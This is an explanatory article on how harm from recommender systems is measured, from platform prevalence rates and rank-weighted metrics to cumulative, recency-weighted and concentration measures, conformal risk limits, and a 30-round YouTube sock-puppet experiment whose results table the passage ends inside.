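# Measuring harm from recommender systems over repeated use

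## What is recommender harm, and how is it usually measured?

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person from a collection too large to browse, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook or products in an online shop. It chooses using records of what that person and other people did before. Researchers, regulators and platforms have tried to measure how much harmful material these systems deliver. They usually report a single percentage, such as the share of last quarter's views that were of prohibited content.

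People use recommenders every day for years, though, and the system adjusts to each of them. A person's clicks in January partly determine what they see in March. Whether a single percentage can capture these changes over time depends on how the system produces a feed.

### How a feed is made

The system first gathers candidates, the items it could show. According to the documentation that X (formerly Twitter) published with its code, the "For You" feed draws posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate. Engagement here means behaviour that platforms record and optimise for, such as clicks, watch time and return visits.

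Ranking turns those predictions into an order. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that the formula Twitter released in 2023 multiplies the predicted probability of each response by a fixed weight, then adds up the products. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. The first post goes higher in the feed, although the user is twice as likely to like the second.

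Many systems then show the *k* candidates with the highest scores, a method known as top-*k* recommendation. The user clicks, watches or scrolls past, and the system adds that response to the user's history, which it uses to make the next set of predictions. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) calls this a feedback loop between recommended content and user preferences. For example, someone who watches two weight-loss videos to the end will probably be shown more of them, and so has more chances to watch them.

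Engagement scores don't account for harm. Platforms mostly address it in separate steps, such as filters that remove prohibited items from the candidates or penalties that lower the ranking of doubtful ones.

### Items, exposures and damage

In this field, "harm" can mean at least three things. A *harmful item* is content that some rule or classifier labels harmful, such as a video that promotes starving oneself. An *exposure* happens each time the platform shows an item to someone, whether or not the person clicks. *Damage* is what happens to the person, such as when a teenager who saw the video starts skipping meals.

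A prohibited video may go unseen, and most people who do see it may be unaffected. Recommendations can also harm users without including any prohibited items. Kovacs, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, cite the case of infertile women whom YouTube repeatedly showed fertility advertisements after they had tried to opt out. Such advertisements are harmless to nearly everyone else. Kovacs and colleagues therefore treat harm as unwanted exposure, which differs from one user to the next. They measure it with content warnings that film and fan-fiction audiences write for each other, such as a warning that an animal dies.

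Lists of the kinds of harm differ according to which sense of the word the compiler had in mind. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, sort videos into six categories:

- information harms, such as fake news and unverified medical treatments
- hate and harassment
- addictive content, such as gambling promotion
- clickbait, including get-rich-quick schemes
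- sexual content
- physical harms, such as self-injury, eating disorders and dangerous challenges

Kovacs and colleagues cite a taxonomy that sorts consequences into five types: representational harm (demeaning portrayals of a group), allocative harm (lost opportunities or resources), quality-of-service harm (a system that works worse for some people), interpersonal harm, and harm to social systems.

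Nearly all routine measurement covers only items or exposures to them. Evidence of damage has to come from people, through surveys or experiments, and is much harder to collect.

### From counting removals to counting views

In 2018 YouTube began to publish how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. This count is hard to interpret because it rises both when people post more prohibited material and when the platform gets better at finding it. It also omits videos the platform missed, and alone it doesn't show whether anyone watched the videos before they were removed.

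YouTube has partly fixed that last defect by reporting removals by view count. In the last quarter of 2019, 64.7% of the removed videos that automated systems had flagged first came down before anyone had watched them, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Since 2023 the company has used finer bands, but the top one is "10,000+", so videos with 11,000 views and 11 million views are counted together.

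For years, Facebook (now Meta) also publicised its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its own systems found before a user reported it. The rate for hate speech had passed 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) warned that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric.

Prevalence is the share of all content views on a platform that fall on content breaking its rules. Facebook (2019) gave the reasoning: content causes harm by being seen, and views are very unevenly spread, so one post may go viral within hours while another sits online for years without a reader. The formula in Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's page on its method, is

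prevalence = estimated views that showed violating content ÷ estimated total views.

Reviewers label a random sample of views because there are too many to label them all. If they check 100,000 views and find 100 violations, the estimated share of violating views is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. A sample of that size will usually contain no cases of a violation that occurs in one view per million. In such cases, Meta publishes only an upper limit. For some violation types, it also samples more heavily where violations are more likely, which narrows the interval for the same amount of labelling.

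YouTube's counterpart is the violative view rate, which the company announced in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, with figures for late 2020 and earlier periods. It also comes from a reviewed sample of views, and it excludes spam. In Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate falls about eightfold, from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

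The two rates count different events. Meta records a view when a post appears on a user's screen, which is close to exposure in the sense used here. YouTube's rate counts views of videos, so it leaves out a harmful thumbnail that the system recommends and the user ignores. The definition of a view can also change. McNeal (2026) reports in *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch* that from 24 August 2026 YouTube was due to count a public view of an ordinary video as soon as playback begins, rather than after 30 seconds. That change concerns the public counters and may not apply to the violative view rate, but a rate that includes two-second plays would measure something different from one that excludes them.

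Either rate can change for several reasons. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and attributes the rise to world events. Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to better enforcement with language models. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because Google had tightened its rules on online gambling. A change of a few hundredths of a percentage point is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that users' experience got better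 or worse.

### Harmful share and position in the feed

Outside researchers cannot sample a platform's views, so they usually collect feeds and label the items. The simplest measure is the harmful share, the fraction of items in a feed that a stated rule or classifier labels harmful. Researchers can compute it over the top *k* items. If three of the top ten are harmful, the share is 30%. Kovacs and colleagues compare recommendations with the user's history using Amplification@*k*. They divide the share of the top *k* items that carry a given warning by the share of items in the user's history that carry it, then subtract 1. If 10% of the films someone has rated contain gore, and 15% of the recommended ones do, amplification is 50%.

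The share of harmful items in the top *k* counts a harmful item in first place the same as one in tenth, although people are less likely to reach the tenth. Rank-weighted measures correct for this, and Oak and colleagues propose two.

Per-Pref-*k* (PP-*k*) is the fraction of the list a user has gone through on reaching the *k*-th harmful item, so higher is better. If the first harmful item in a 20-item list is in position 7, PP-1 is 7/20 = 0.35.

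Exponentially Weighted Normalization (EWN) gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. The score *S* of a list is the sum of the weights of the positions that hold harmless items. Oak and colleagues then rescale it between the worst and best possible orderings of the same items:

EWN = (*S* − *S*_min) / (*S*_max − *S*_min).

A value of 1 means that every harmless item comes before every harmful one, and 0 means the reverse.

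They used these measures to test whether a language model could move harmful items down a feed. They showed the model two items at a time and asked which was more harmful, allowing it to answer "none". An item got a point each time the model picked it, and the items with the fewest points went to the top. Sorting a feed this way takes many comparisons, since a list of 20 items contains 190 pairs. The researchers drew the test lists at random from a set of labelled YouTube videos, with 100 lists at each of five levels of harmful content from 10% to 50%. The main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now old. They compared it with two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments, and OpenAI's Moderation API.

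The table converts PP-1 into positions in the 20-item list. "Few-shot" means the prompt included examples of harmful content. The last row follows from the definitions.

| Ordering | First harmful item, 10% harmful | First harmful item, 50% harmful | EWN, 10% harmful | EWN, 50% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (random) | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.874 | 0.487 |
| Perspective API | 8.3 | 2.0 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
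| OpenAI Moderation API | 9.3 | 2.0 | 0.898 | 0.547 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, few-shot | 11.7 | 3.2 | 0.944 | 0.720 |
| Perfect ordering | 19 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The language model beat both classifiers at every level of harmful content. Some of that advantage probably comes from coverage, since toxicity classifiers aren't designed to detect clickbait or gambling. On a separate dataset labelled only for hate speech, all the methods scored above 0.99. Scores also varied between language models. With 30% harmful content, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an EWN of 0.864 and the small open model Mistral-7B reached 0.824, while Llama2-13B reached only 0.742, below OpenAI's classifier at 0.760.

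Re-ranking looks less effective when judged by the positions of harmful videos than by EWN scores. When half the list was harmful, it moved the first harmful video from about second place to about third, whereas a perfect ordering would have put it eleventh.

EWN scores also depend on how much harmful content a list contains, although Oak and colleagues present them as comparable across lists with different amounts. Their randomly ordered lists score 0.874 when 10% of the items are harmful and 0.487 when 50% are, even though the ordering method is the same. EWN is safest for comparing methods on the same lists. A third measure in the paper, the harmless share of the top *k* items, is even harder to use. For the first five items of unsorted lists, it stays between 0.70 and 0.75 at every level of harmful content, whereas random order should give about 0.9 when 10% of the items are harmful and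 about 0.5 when 50% are.

The experiment tests immediate suppression. The method removes nothing, so a user who scrolls to the end of the list sees every harmful video in it, and a list that is half harmful can still score a perfect EWN of 1. No users take part, so there are no clicks, no changes to a user's history and no second list. The experiment is a reasonable test of sorting, but it covers only the first minute or so of what a recommender does to someone over a month.

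### What a snapshot leaves out

All the measures above are snapshot metrics, which describe one feed or one moment and don't account for earlier or later exposure. Prevalence is one of them even though it covers a whole quarter, because it pools views without tracking each user from one view to the next. Snapshot metrics don't capture how exposure accumulates, how far it concentrates on a few users, harmful content that breaks no rule, or how a recommendation affects later ones.

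Even a low prevalence can add up to many harmful exposures over repeated use. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who sees 300 items a day sees about nine violating items a month and about 110 a year. The total also depends on how much people use the platform. If prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.08% while the average user views 50% more items, that user's harmful exposure rises by a fifth even though the published figure has improved. Cumulative harm can also come from many exposures that might each be harmless alone. One video about cutting calories is ordinary advice, but a feed of little else for weeks may affect a fourteen-year-old quite differently. Any measure that labels items one at a time will miss this, however accurate the labels are. Adding up exposure over sessions is a separate problem with its own formulas.

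Prevalence doesn't show how harmful views are distributed across people. In a billion views, a prevalence of 0.1% means a million harmful views, which could be one each for a million people or a thousand each for a thousand people. A sample of unconnected views can't distinguish the two cases. Meta's stated assumption is that impact is proportional to the number of views. If that holds exactly, both cases do equal damage in total. If the hundredth exposure does more damage than the first, the concentrated case is far worse, and if people grow numb, it may be milder. Prevalence data can't show which is true. Facebook argued for counting views because they are unevenly spread across posts. They are surely uneven across people too, particularly when a system learns who lingers on what, so the same reasoning would favour counting per person.

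Prevalence and the violative view rate count content as harmful only if it breaks the platform's rules. Other definitions, which can include content that breaks no rule, give very different numbers. Oak and colleagues treat 30% as the typical share of harmful content on platforms, based on survey evidence, and also cite a meta-analysis in which 8–10% of recommendations posed detectable risks. YouTube's own violative view rate is around 0.1%. Most of this gap probably comes from the different definitions, since Oak and colleagues' six categories include celebrity gossip and video-game play, which YouTube does not seek to ban.

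The boundary is just as contested for more serious material. *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026) describes a study by the Global Disinformation Index, where Woods is policy research director. Language models labelled 19,297 videos using a definition of hate speech that follows the Council of Europe's, and analysts checked 200 of them. YouTube permits much of what the study flagged because its own definition is narrower. Woods expects critics to object that the study counts lawful speech. That objection has some merit, since an outside definition is not correct merely because it is broader. But a platform that grades itself by its own rules can also improve its score by relaxing them. YouTube also recognises harm outside the metric, since Google lists reducing recommendations of "borderline content" as a policy separate from removing violations.

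**Effects on later recommendations.** A feed with no harmful items can still make harm more likely later. Chee and colleagues build a mathematical model of a platform that never recommends anything harmful, where harmful material exists only elsewhere. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or finds something independently, and the user's tastes shift towards whatever they chose. A run of harmless recommendations can therefore move someone's tastes closer to the harmful material and make them more likely to seek it out, even though the harmful share of the feed stays at zero. Chee and colleagues tested their methods on a simulation that started from real film ratings, so their result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

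The same loop complicates the re-ranking experiment. Moving harmful videos down a list should reduce clicks on them, which might lead the system to recommend fewer of them next time. In that case, a one-list test understates the benefit. But the user may instead scroll further to find them, and the system may treat those clicks as evidence of a strong preference. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes with a test that ends after one list.

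## How can exposure be added up over many sessions?

A test that continues past the first list of recommendations produces a sequence of feeds for each user. Researchers can reduce that sequence to one number in several ways, and different methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Choosing a method requires an assumption about how harm arises.

### Net change and cumulative exposure

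The usual approach is to divide a person's use into rounds. In each round the system recommends, the user chooses, and the choice enters the user's history. Let *n*_t be the number of items the system shows in round *t*, and *h*_t the number of those that are harmful. Over *T* rounds,

- harmful share in round *t* = *h*_t ÷ *n*_t
- net change = (*h*_T ÷ *n*_T) − (*h*_1 ÷ *n*_1)
- cumulative exposure, as a count = *h*_1 + *h*_2 + … + *h*_T
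- cumulative exposure, as a share = (*h*_1 + … + *h*_T) ÷ (*n*_1 + … + *n*_T)

Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak used net change and the cumulative share in a 30-round experiment with simulated YouTube users (*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*).

Suppose a platform compares two policies over five rounds, with one 20-item feed per round. Policy A shows many harmful items per feed at first and fewer later, while policy B shows the same number in every feed. The last column shows policy B if its users open two feeds per round.

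| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy B, twice the feeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful items in each round | 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Harmful share, first round | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful share, last round | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Net change | −30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative exposure, count | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Cumulative exposure, share | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Policy A is far better on net change, and policy B is slightly better on cumulative exposure. Net change suits someone who mainly wants to know where the system is heading. If both policies continue as they ended, their cumulative totals are equal at 12 in the sixth round, and A is better from the seventh. Any cumulative total therefore depends on when the researcher stops counting. For a policy that will run for a year, the final state probably matters more than the first five rounds.

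Net change compares only the first and last rounds, so a user whose feed has no harmful items in either but is entirely harmful in between scores zero, the same as a user who never saw anything harmful. It is also noisy for any one person. If each item independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the harmful share of a 20-item feed has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, and the difference between two such feeds has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. A ten-point improvement in one person's feed could therefore easily be luck. Averaging the difference over 1,000 users reduces its standard deviation to 0.3 points.

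### Count or share?

The cumulative count makes sense if each exposure adds about the same harm, whatever else the person sees. The share makes sense if harm depends on the mix, for example because people judge what is normal from what fills their feed. Both measures rank policies the same way as long as usage stays constant. If policy B's users open twice as many feeds, B's share stays at 10% but its count doubles to 20, so B now looks worse than A on the count.

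Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue for measuring exposure as a share of everything people see, and object to large counts that circulate without that total. For instance, Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press repeated the figure widely. Far fewer people noticed the estimate that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues think the effects were probably small because the proportion was so small. That seems reasonable for persuasion, where other messages compete with the false one. It's less convincing for a video that shows someone how to hurt themselves, since 10,000 harmless videos don't obviously cancel it out.

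The number of harmful posts a user sees can fall by more than their share of all posts viewed, as an experiment in India shows. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied a TikTok-like platform that replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Kalra used the platform's own political label and Google's Perspective API to identify "toxic" posts attacking India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with the usual algorithm saw about 19 toxic posts out of 247. Random feeds cut the number of toxic posts by 27%, but also cut total posts viewed by 14%. The toxic share therefore fell from about 7.7% to about 6.5%, a relative drop of 15%. Roughly half of the reduction in the count came from people using the app less.

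Whether that half counts as a success depends on what people did instead. In Kalra's survey, the users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. A count from one platform may therefore overstate how much a person's total exposure fell.

The cumulative share of harmful items can be calculated across users in two ways. Li and colleagues' formula adds up the harmful items shown to all users and divides by everything the system showed them, so heavy users count for more. The alternative is to compute each person's share and then average the shares, which counts every user equally. If one person sees 20 harmful items among 1,000 and another sees 10 among 100, the first method gives 30/1,100, or 2.7%, while the second gives 6%, the average of 2% and 10%.

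It isn't always clear whether a paper reports a sum or an average. Li and colleagues also describe a per-user version of their measure as the sum of harmful percentages across all rounds. A share of about 1% in each of 30 rounds would add up to about 30, but the values they report for YouTube's "Up-Next" queue are close to 1%, so these are presumably averages.

### Recent exposure, bursts and first contact

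A plain count gives a video watched last January the same weight as one watched this morning. Drug safety researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they need to relate a patient's whole history of doses to a later illness. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) points out that summing past doses implies that they all affect today's risk equally, even after the patient has stopped taking the drug.

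The remedy is to weight each exposure by how long ago it happened. In the notation above, the weighted index in *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* becomes

weighted exposure = *w*_1 × *h*_1 + *w*_2 × *h*_2 + … + *w*_T × *h*_T.

A simple choice is to give the latest round a weight of 1 and multiply the weight by a constant *d* for each round further back. With *d* = 0.5, policy A scores 6 × 1/16 + 4 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.4, and policy B scores 3.9. With *d* = 0.9, A scores 8.5 and B scores 8.2, so the ranking flips. The two policies tie when *d* is about 0.88. The ranking therefore depends on how quickly the effects of exposure fade, which the formula doesn't determine.

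Drug researchers used to set the weights in advance, using facts such as how long a drug stays in the body. More recent studies estimate them from patients' outcomes. Kelly and colleagues found 11 studies that compared estimated weights with conventional exposure measures such as current use. The estimated weights fitted the data better in ten studies and equally well in the other. In the two studies that fixed the weights in advance, the weighted model fitted worse than the conventional ones, but the conventional models also made extra adjustments for differences between patients.

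The estimated time spans range from days to years. Doses of the sedative flurazepam taken more than ten days earlier did not affect the risk of falls, while doses of glucocorticoids, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, affected the risk of infection for up to two and a half years. Different kinds of harmful content could plausibly differ as much. Budak and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and beliefs tend to decay quickly, which would support a low *d* for misinformation but is little evidence about distress or eating disorders. Estimating the weights would require outcome data linked to each person's exposure history. Without such data, it seems safer to report results for several values of *d* than to pick one.

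**Bursts.** Weighting by recency still treats ten harmful items in a row much like ten scattered over the same week. If harm comes from having no relief between exposures, a better measure is the longest run of consecutive harmful items, or the number of runs above some length. Similarly, *Peak Inhalation Exposure Metrics Used in Occupational Epidemiologic and Exposure Studies* explains that many workplace chemicals have short-term or ceiling limits because short, intense exposures can overwhelm the body's defences.

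The length of a run of consecutive harmful items depends on the order of items within each feed. If each feed groups its harmful items together, the longest run is six for policy A and two for policy B. If no two harmful items are adjacent, the longest run is one for both policies. If runs are instead counted as consecutive feeds containing any harmful item, B has the longer run, with five feeds to A's three. Researchers also have to decide whether a harmless advertisement breaks a run and whether a run can continue from one feed into the next.

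These decisions can change a study's conclusion, as happened with formaldehyde. *Peak Exposures in Epidemiologic Studies and Cancer Risks* (Checkoway, Lees and colleagues, 2019) describes a large study of industrial workers that linked blood cancers to peak exposure, but not to cumulative exposure, average intensity, duration or the number of peaks. That study defined a peak relative to the normal level in each worker's job. When Checkoway and other researchers reanalysed the data with a fixed concentration as the cutoff, the link with myeloid leukaemia weakened, and they found no link with its acute form. Despite such cases, the US Environmental Protection Agency used cumulative exposure for all six of the 2019 paper's chemicals whose risk it had estimated from human studies. Researchers who count bursts of harmful content should probably fix the definition of a burst before looking at the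 outcomes.

**Time to first exposure.** For some harms, the first encounter may matter most. For example, a young child might come across pornography, or a single video could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. The natural measure is the number of items or rounds until the first harmful one. If a feed of *n* items contains *h* harmful ones in random order, the first appears on average at position (*n* + 1) ÷ (*h* + 1). Policy A's users would see their first harmful item at about position three, and policy B's at about position seven.

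If researchers drop users who never see a harmful item during the study and average over the rest, a policy that protects nearly everyone can look worse than one that protects nobody. They can avoid this by plotting the share of users who remain unexposed after each round.

### How exposure is spread across users

So far each policy has treated all its users alike. Suppose instead that ten users have 100 harmful views between them. They could have ten each, or one user could have 91 and the other nine could have one each. The total, the average and (if everyone sees the same number of items) the harmful share are the same in both cases.

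Economists measure this kind of difference when they study income. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, applied two of their measures to the likes and retweets that Twitter authors received, and both work equally well for harmful views per user. The Gini coefficient compares every user with every other. If *x*_p is the number of harmful views for user *p*, and there are *N* users, then

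Gini = (sum of |*x*_p − *x*_q| over all pairs *p*, *q*) ÷ (2 × *N* × total harmful views),

where the sum counts each pair in both directions. It is 0 when everyone has the same exposure. In the concentrated case, the heavy user differs from each of the nine others by 90, so the sum is 2 × 9 × 90 = 1,620. Dividing by 2 × 10 × 100 gives 0.81, close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten users.

The other measure is the share of all harmful views that goes to the most exposed 1% of users. With only ten people, the nearest equivalent is the top 10%, which is one person. That person has 10% of the harmful views in the even case and 91% in the concentrated one.

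A third option is to report the share of users above a threshold, which suits the belief that exposure does little damage until it passes some level. The choice of threshold can change which case looks worse. With a threshold of 50 harmful views, 10% of users are above it in the concentrated case and none in the even case. With a threshold of five, the shares are 10% and 100%. Unless there is independent evidence for a particular threshold, it is safer to report results for several.

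The two cases are equally bad under Meta's assumption that damage is proportional to the number of views. If damage grows with the square of the number of views, the concentrated case is about eight times as bad as the even one (91² + 9 = 8,290, against 10 × 10² = 1,000). If it grows only with the square root, the even case is about 1.7 times as bad as the concentrated one.

Real exposure looks much more like the concentrated case. Budak and colleagues collected several examples from the United States:

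- 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election.
- 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to tweets from Russian influence accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%.
- 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

They think real-world harm is most likely in these tails, and argue that platforms should be held accountable for exposure there. Because exposure is so skewed, the average is higher than what a typical user sees.

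Measures of concentration can also mislead when reported without the total. Doubling everyone's exposure to harmful content leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, and a platform can lower the coefficient by showing more harmful content to people who used to see little. In Kalra's experiment, random feeds made exposure more equal partly by showing more toxic posts to the users who had previously seen the fewest. Those users went from seeing 10 toxic posts a month to 13, while users who had seen the most went from 38 to about 19, a 49% drop.

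The Gini coefficient also doesn't show who the exposed people are. In the example above, it would be 0.81 whether the heavy user was a depressed teenager or a content moderator. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with six people in two groups. When two people from different groups swap their holdings, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25, but the gap between the groups' averages disappears. In their Twitter data, inequality between individuals and inequality between groups tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of up to 0.78. But those data cover likes and retweets, and the result may not hold for views of harmful content.

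### Setting a limit in advance

The measures above describe exposure after it has happened, but a platform might want to promise in advance that unwanted content will stay below some level. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past data to choose a cutoff with a guaranteed limit on the average error. An item counts as unwanted if the user flags it, for example by pressing a "do not recommend" button. The method controls the fraction of items in a feed that the user flags, which is a harmful share in which each user decides what counts as harmful.

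The method works on top of an existing recommender, which gives every candidate item a score. The platform removes items that score below a threshold λ, and the problem is to choose λ. It does so with a calibration set, which consists of past data that the recommender did not learn from and that includes users' flags. For each possible λ, the platform computes the average unwanted share across *n* calibration feeds. It then picks the lowest λ for which

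(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)) × average unwanted share + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target, such as 2%. The extra 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) covers the possibility that the next feed, which nobody has seen yet, is entirely unwanted. With 99 calibration feeds and a 2% target, the calibration average has to be about 1.0% or lower. With 999 feeds it can be as high as 1.9%. The theorem then guarantees that the expected unwanted share of a new feed is at most α, however good or bad the recommender is.

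The guarantee needs two conditions. The new feed must be statistically similar to the calibration feeds, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. Raising the threshold must also never increase the unwanted share of the feed. Removing items can sometimes increase that share, although De Toni and colleagues say it cannot. If a 20-item feed has one unwanted item, removing ten harmless ones raises the share from 5% to 10%. De Toni and colleagues do mention a standard fix, which is to use the worst result at that threshold or any stricter one.

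Removal can also leave nothing to recommend. If the recommender gives its highest score to an unwanted video, any threshold that removes that video also removes everything below it. De Toni and colleagues therefore also tried filling the gaps with videos that the user had already watched and not flagged.

The experiment tested both versions on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, covering 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million interactions. It used feeds of 20 items and four different scoring models. Both removal and replacement met the target with every model. Removal tended to overshoot the target, and it sharply reduced ranking quality (how well the list's order matched what people watched) as the target became stricter. Replacement preserved more of that quality, but it missed the target when the pool included videos that the user had skipped the first time,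 because some people flagged these on seeing them again. Requiring at least some watch time on the first viewing solved this.

Users rarely flag videos, which limits what the guarantee covers. About 29% of users in the original data gave any negative feedback during the month, and De Toni and colleagues analysed only those users. Even among them, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in 100, so an ordinary Kuaishou feed would probably meet a 2% limit on flagged videos without any filtering. Many people presumably scroll past what they dislike without flagging it, and a guarantee based on flags doesn't count those exposures.

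Even when every feed stays within its limit, a person's total exposure can grow with each feed they open. Expected values add, so a 2% limit on unwanted items in each of 30 feeds of 20 items allows an expected total of up to 0.02 × 20 × 30 = 12 unwanted items. Someone who opens three such feeds a day for 30 days could expect up to 36. To keep the expected total to three over 30 feeds, the platform would need a 0.5% limit, and a lower one for people who open more feeds.

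The bound also applies to the average across users, so a platform could meet it with 12 unwanted items for everyone, or with 120 for a tenth of its users and none for the rest. De Toni and colleagues found some unevenness of this kind. People who flag many videos disproportionately influence the shared threshold, so people who rarely flag anything may lose more videos than the target requires. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each user who has provided enough data.

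A more basic problem is that the total of 12 is valid only if the guarantee still holds for the thirtieth feed. De Toni and colleagues tested their method on past records, so no user responded to a filtered feed, and they assumed that what people find unwanted stays the same over time. In real use, people would respond to the filtered feeds, and their responses would shape later feeds. Those feeds would no longer resemble the calibration feeds, so the first condition of the theorem would fail. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this problem as feedback covariate shift. De Toni and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold periodically, which should help but doesn't restore the guarantee between updates.

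Online versions of the method instead adjust the threshold after every round. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) uses one for whole recommendation sessions, but it controls how often the system discards every valuable item, and its tests don't involve harm. The same rule could limit the proportion of feeds that contain something harmful. After a harmful feed, the threshold rises by η × (1 − α), where η is a chosen step size. After a clean feed, it falls by η × α. With a 2% target (α = 0.02) and a step size of 0.05, each harmful feed raises the threshold by 0.049 and each clean feed lowers it by 0.001. It takes 49 clean feeds to undo one harmful one, so the long-run rate settles at one harmful feed in 50.

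This rule is attractive because its guarantee holds even when later feeds don't resemble earlier ones. Si and Wei prove that after *T* rounds the observed rate differs from the target by at most (*W* + η) ÷ (η × *T*), where *W* is the range of the scores and thresholds involved and η is the step size. If *W* is 1 and η is 0.05, the rate after 1,000 feeds is within 2.1 percentage points of the target. After 30 feeds the margin is 70 percentage points, which is too wide to protect one person over a month. A larger step narrows the margin but makes the filter vary more from one feed to the next.

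The rule also needs to know whether each feed was harmful. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with cases where that information arrives late or never, such as when someone flags a video days later or just closes the app. A platform could reach 1,000 feeds within seconds by sharing one threshold across all its users, but the guarantee would then cover only their combined average. If 20 of those 1,000 feeds were harmful, the platform would still meet a 2% target even if one person saw all 20 in a row.

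## What did a 30-round experiment on YouTube find?

Researchers have to run a filter on a live platform for many rounds to see how the recommender responds once the filter changes what people watch. Li and colleagues did this on YouTube around May 2025 with sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. They wanted to know whether a tool on the user's device could reduce harmful video recommendations without YouTube's cooperation.

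### The design

Each puppet was a Chrome browser with its own cookies and viewing history. It first played about 100 training videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the group, 0%, 25% or 50% of these videos showed harmful content, meaning hate and harassment, sexual content or physical harm.

In each of the next 30 rounds, the puppet collected YouTube's recommendations, and a classifier scored every video for harm using its title and description. The tool then altered the list, and the puppet watched one video from the altered list, which added that video to its history.

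The tool altered the list in one of two ways. *Downranking* sorted the whole list from the lowest harm score to the highest. *Replacement* kept the order but swapped each video that scored 0.8 or higher for a random harmless one from a pool. A comparison group had no intervention. Li and colleagues tested all three treatments on the Homepage and on Up-Next, the queue of videos related to the current one. With three training levels, this made 18 conditions, each with 1,000 puppets.

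Puppets chose videos by position alone. The chance of picking the video in position *i* was proportional to 0.9^(*i* − 1), so each video was 90% as likely to be picked as the one above it. In a 20-item list, the first video would get about 11% of clicks and the last about 1.5%.

### Results by interface and training history

In the last round, 4.16% of the videos YouTube recommended to puppets with either intervention were harmful, compared with 4.70% for puppets without one. These averages combine two interfaces with very different rates. On the Homepage, 8.48% of recommendations were harmful with no intervention, 8.13% with replacement and 7.00% with downranking. On Up-Next, the rates were 0.93%, 0.84% and 0.64%.

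The table gives the results for each training group. Net change is in percentage points, from round 0 (before the intervention began) to round 30.

| Interface and training | Net change, no intervention | Net change, replacement | Net change, downranking | Cumulative, no intervention | Cumulative, replacement | Cumulative, downranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homepage, 0% harmful | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 | 7.33% | 7.07% | 6.19% |
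| Homepage, 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 8.48% | 8.12% | 7.37% |
| Homepage, 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 | 10.23% | 9.64% | 8.68% |
| Up-Next, 0% | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0.96% | 0.91% | 0.75% |
| Up-Next, 25% | −2.4 | −1.9 | −2.2 | 1.06% | 0.94% | 0.80% |
| Up-Next, 50% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −3.2 | 1.24% | 1.08% | 0.97% |

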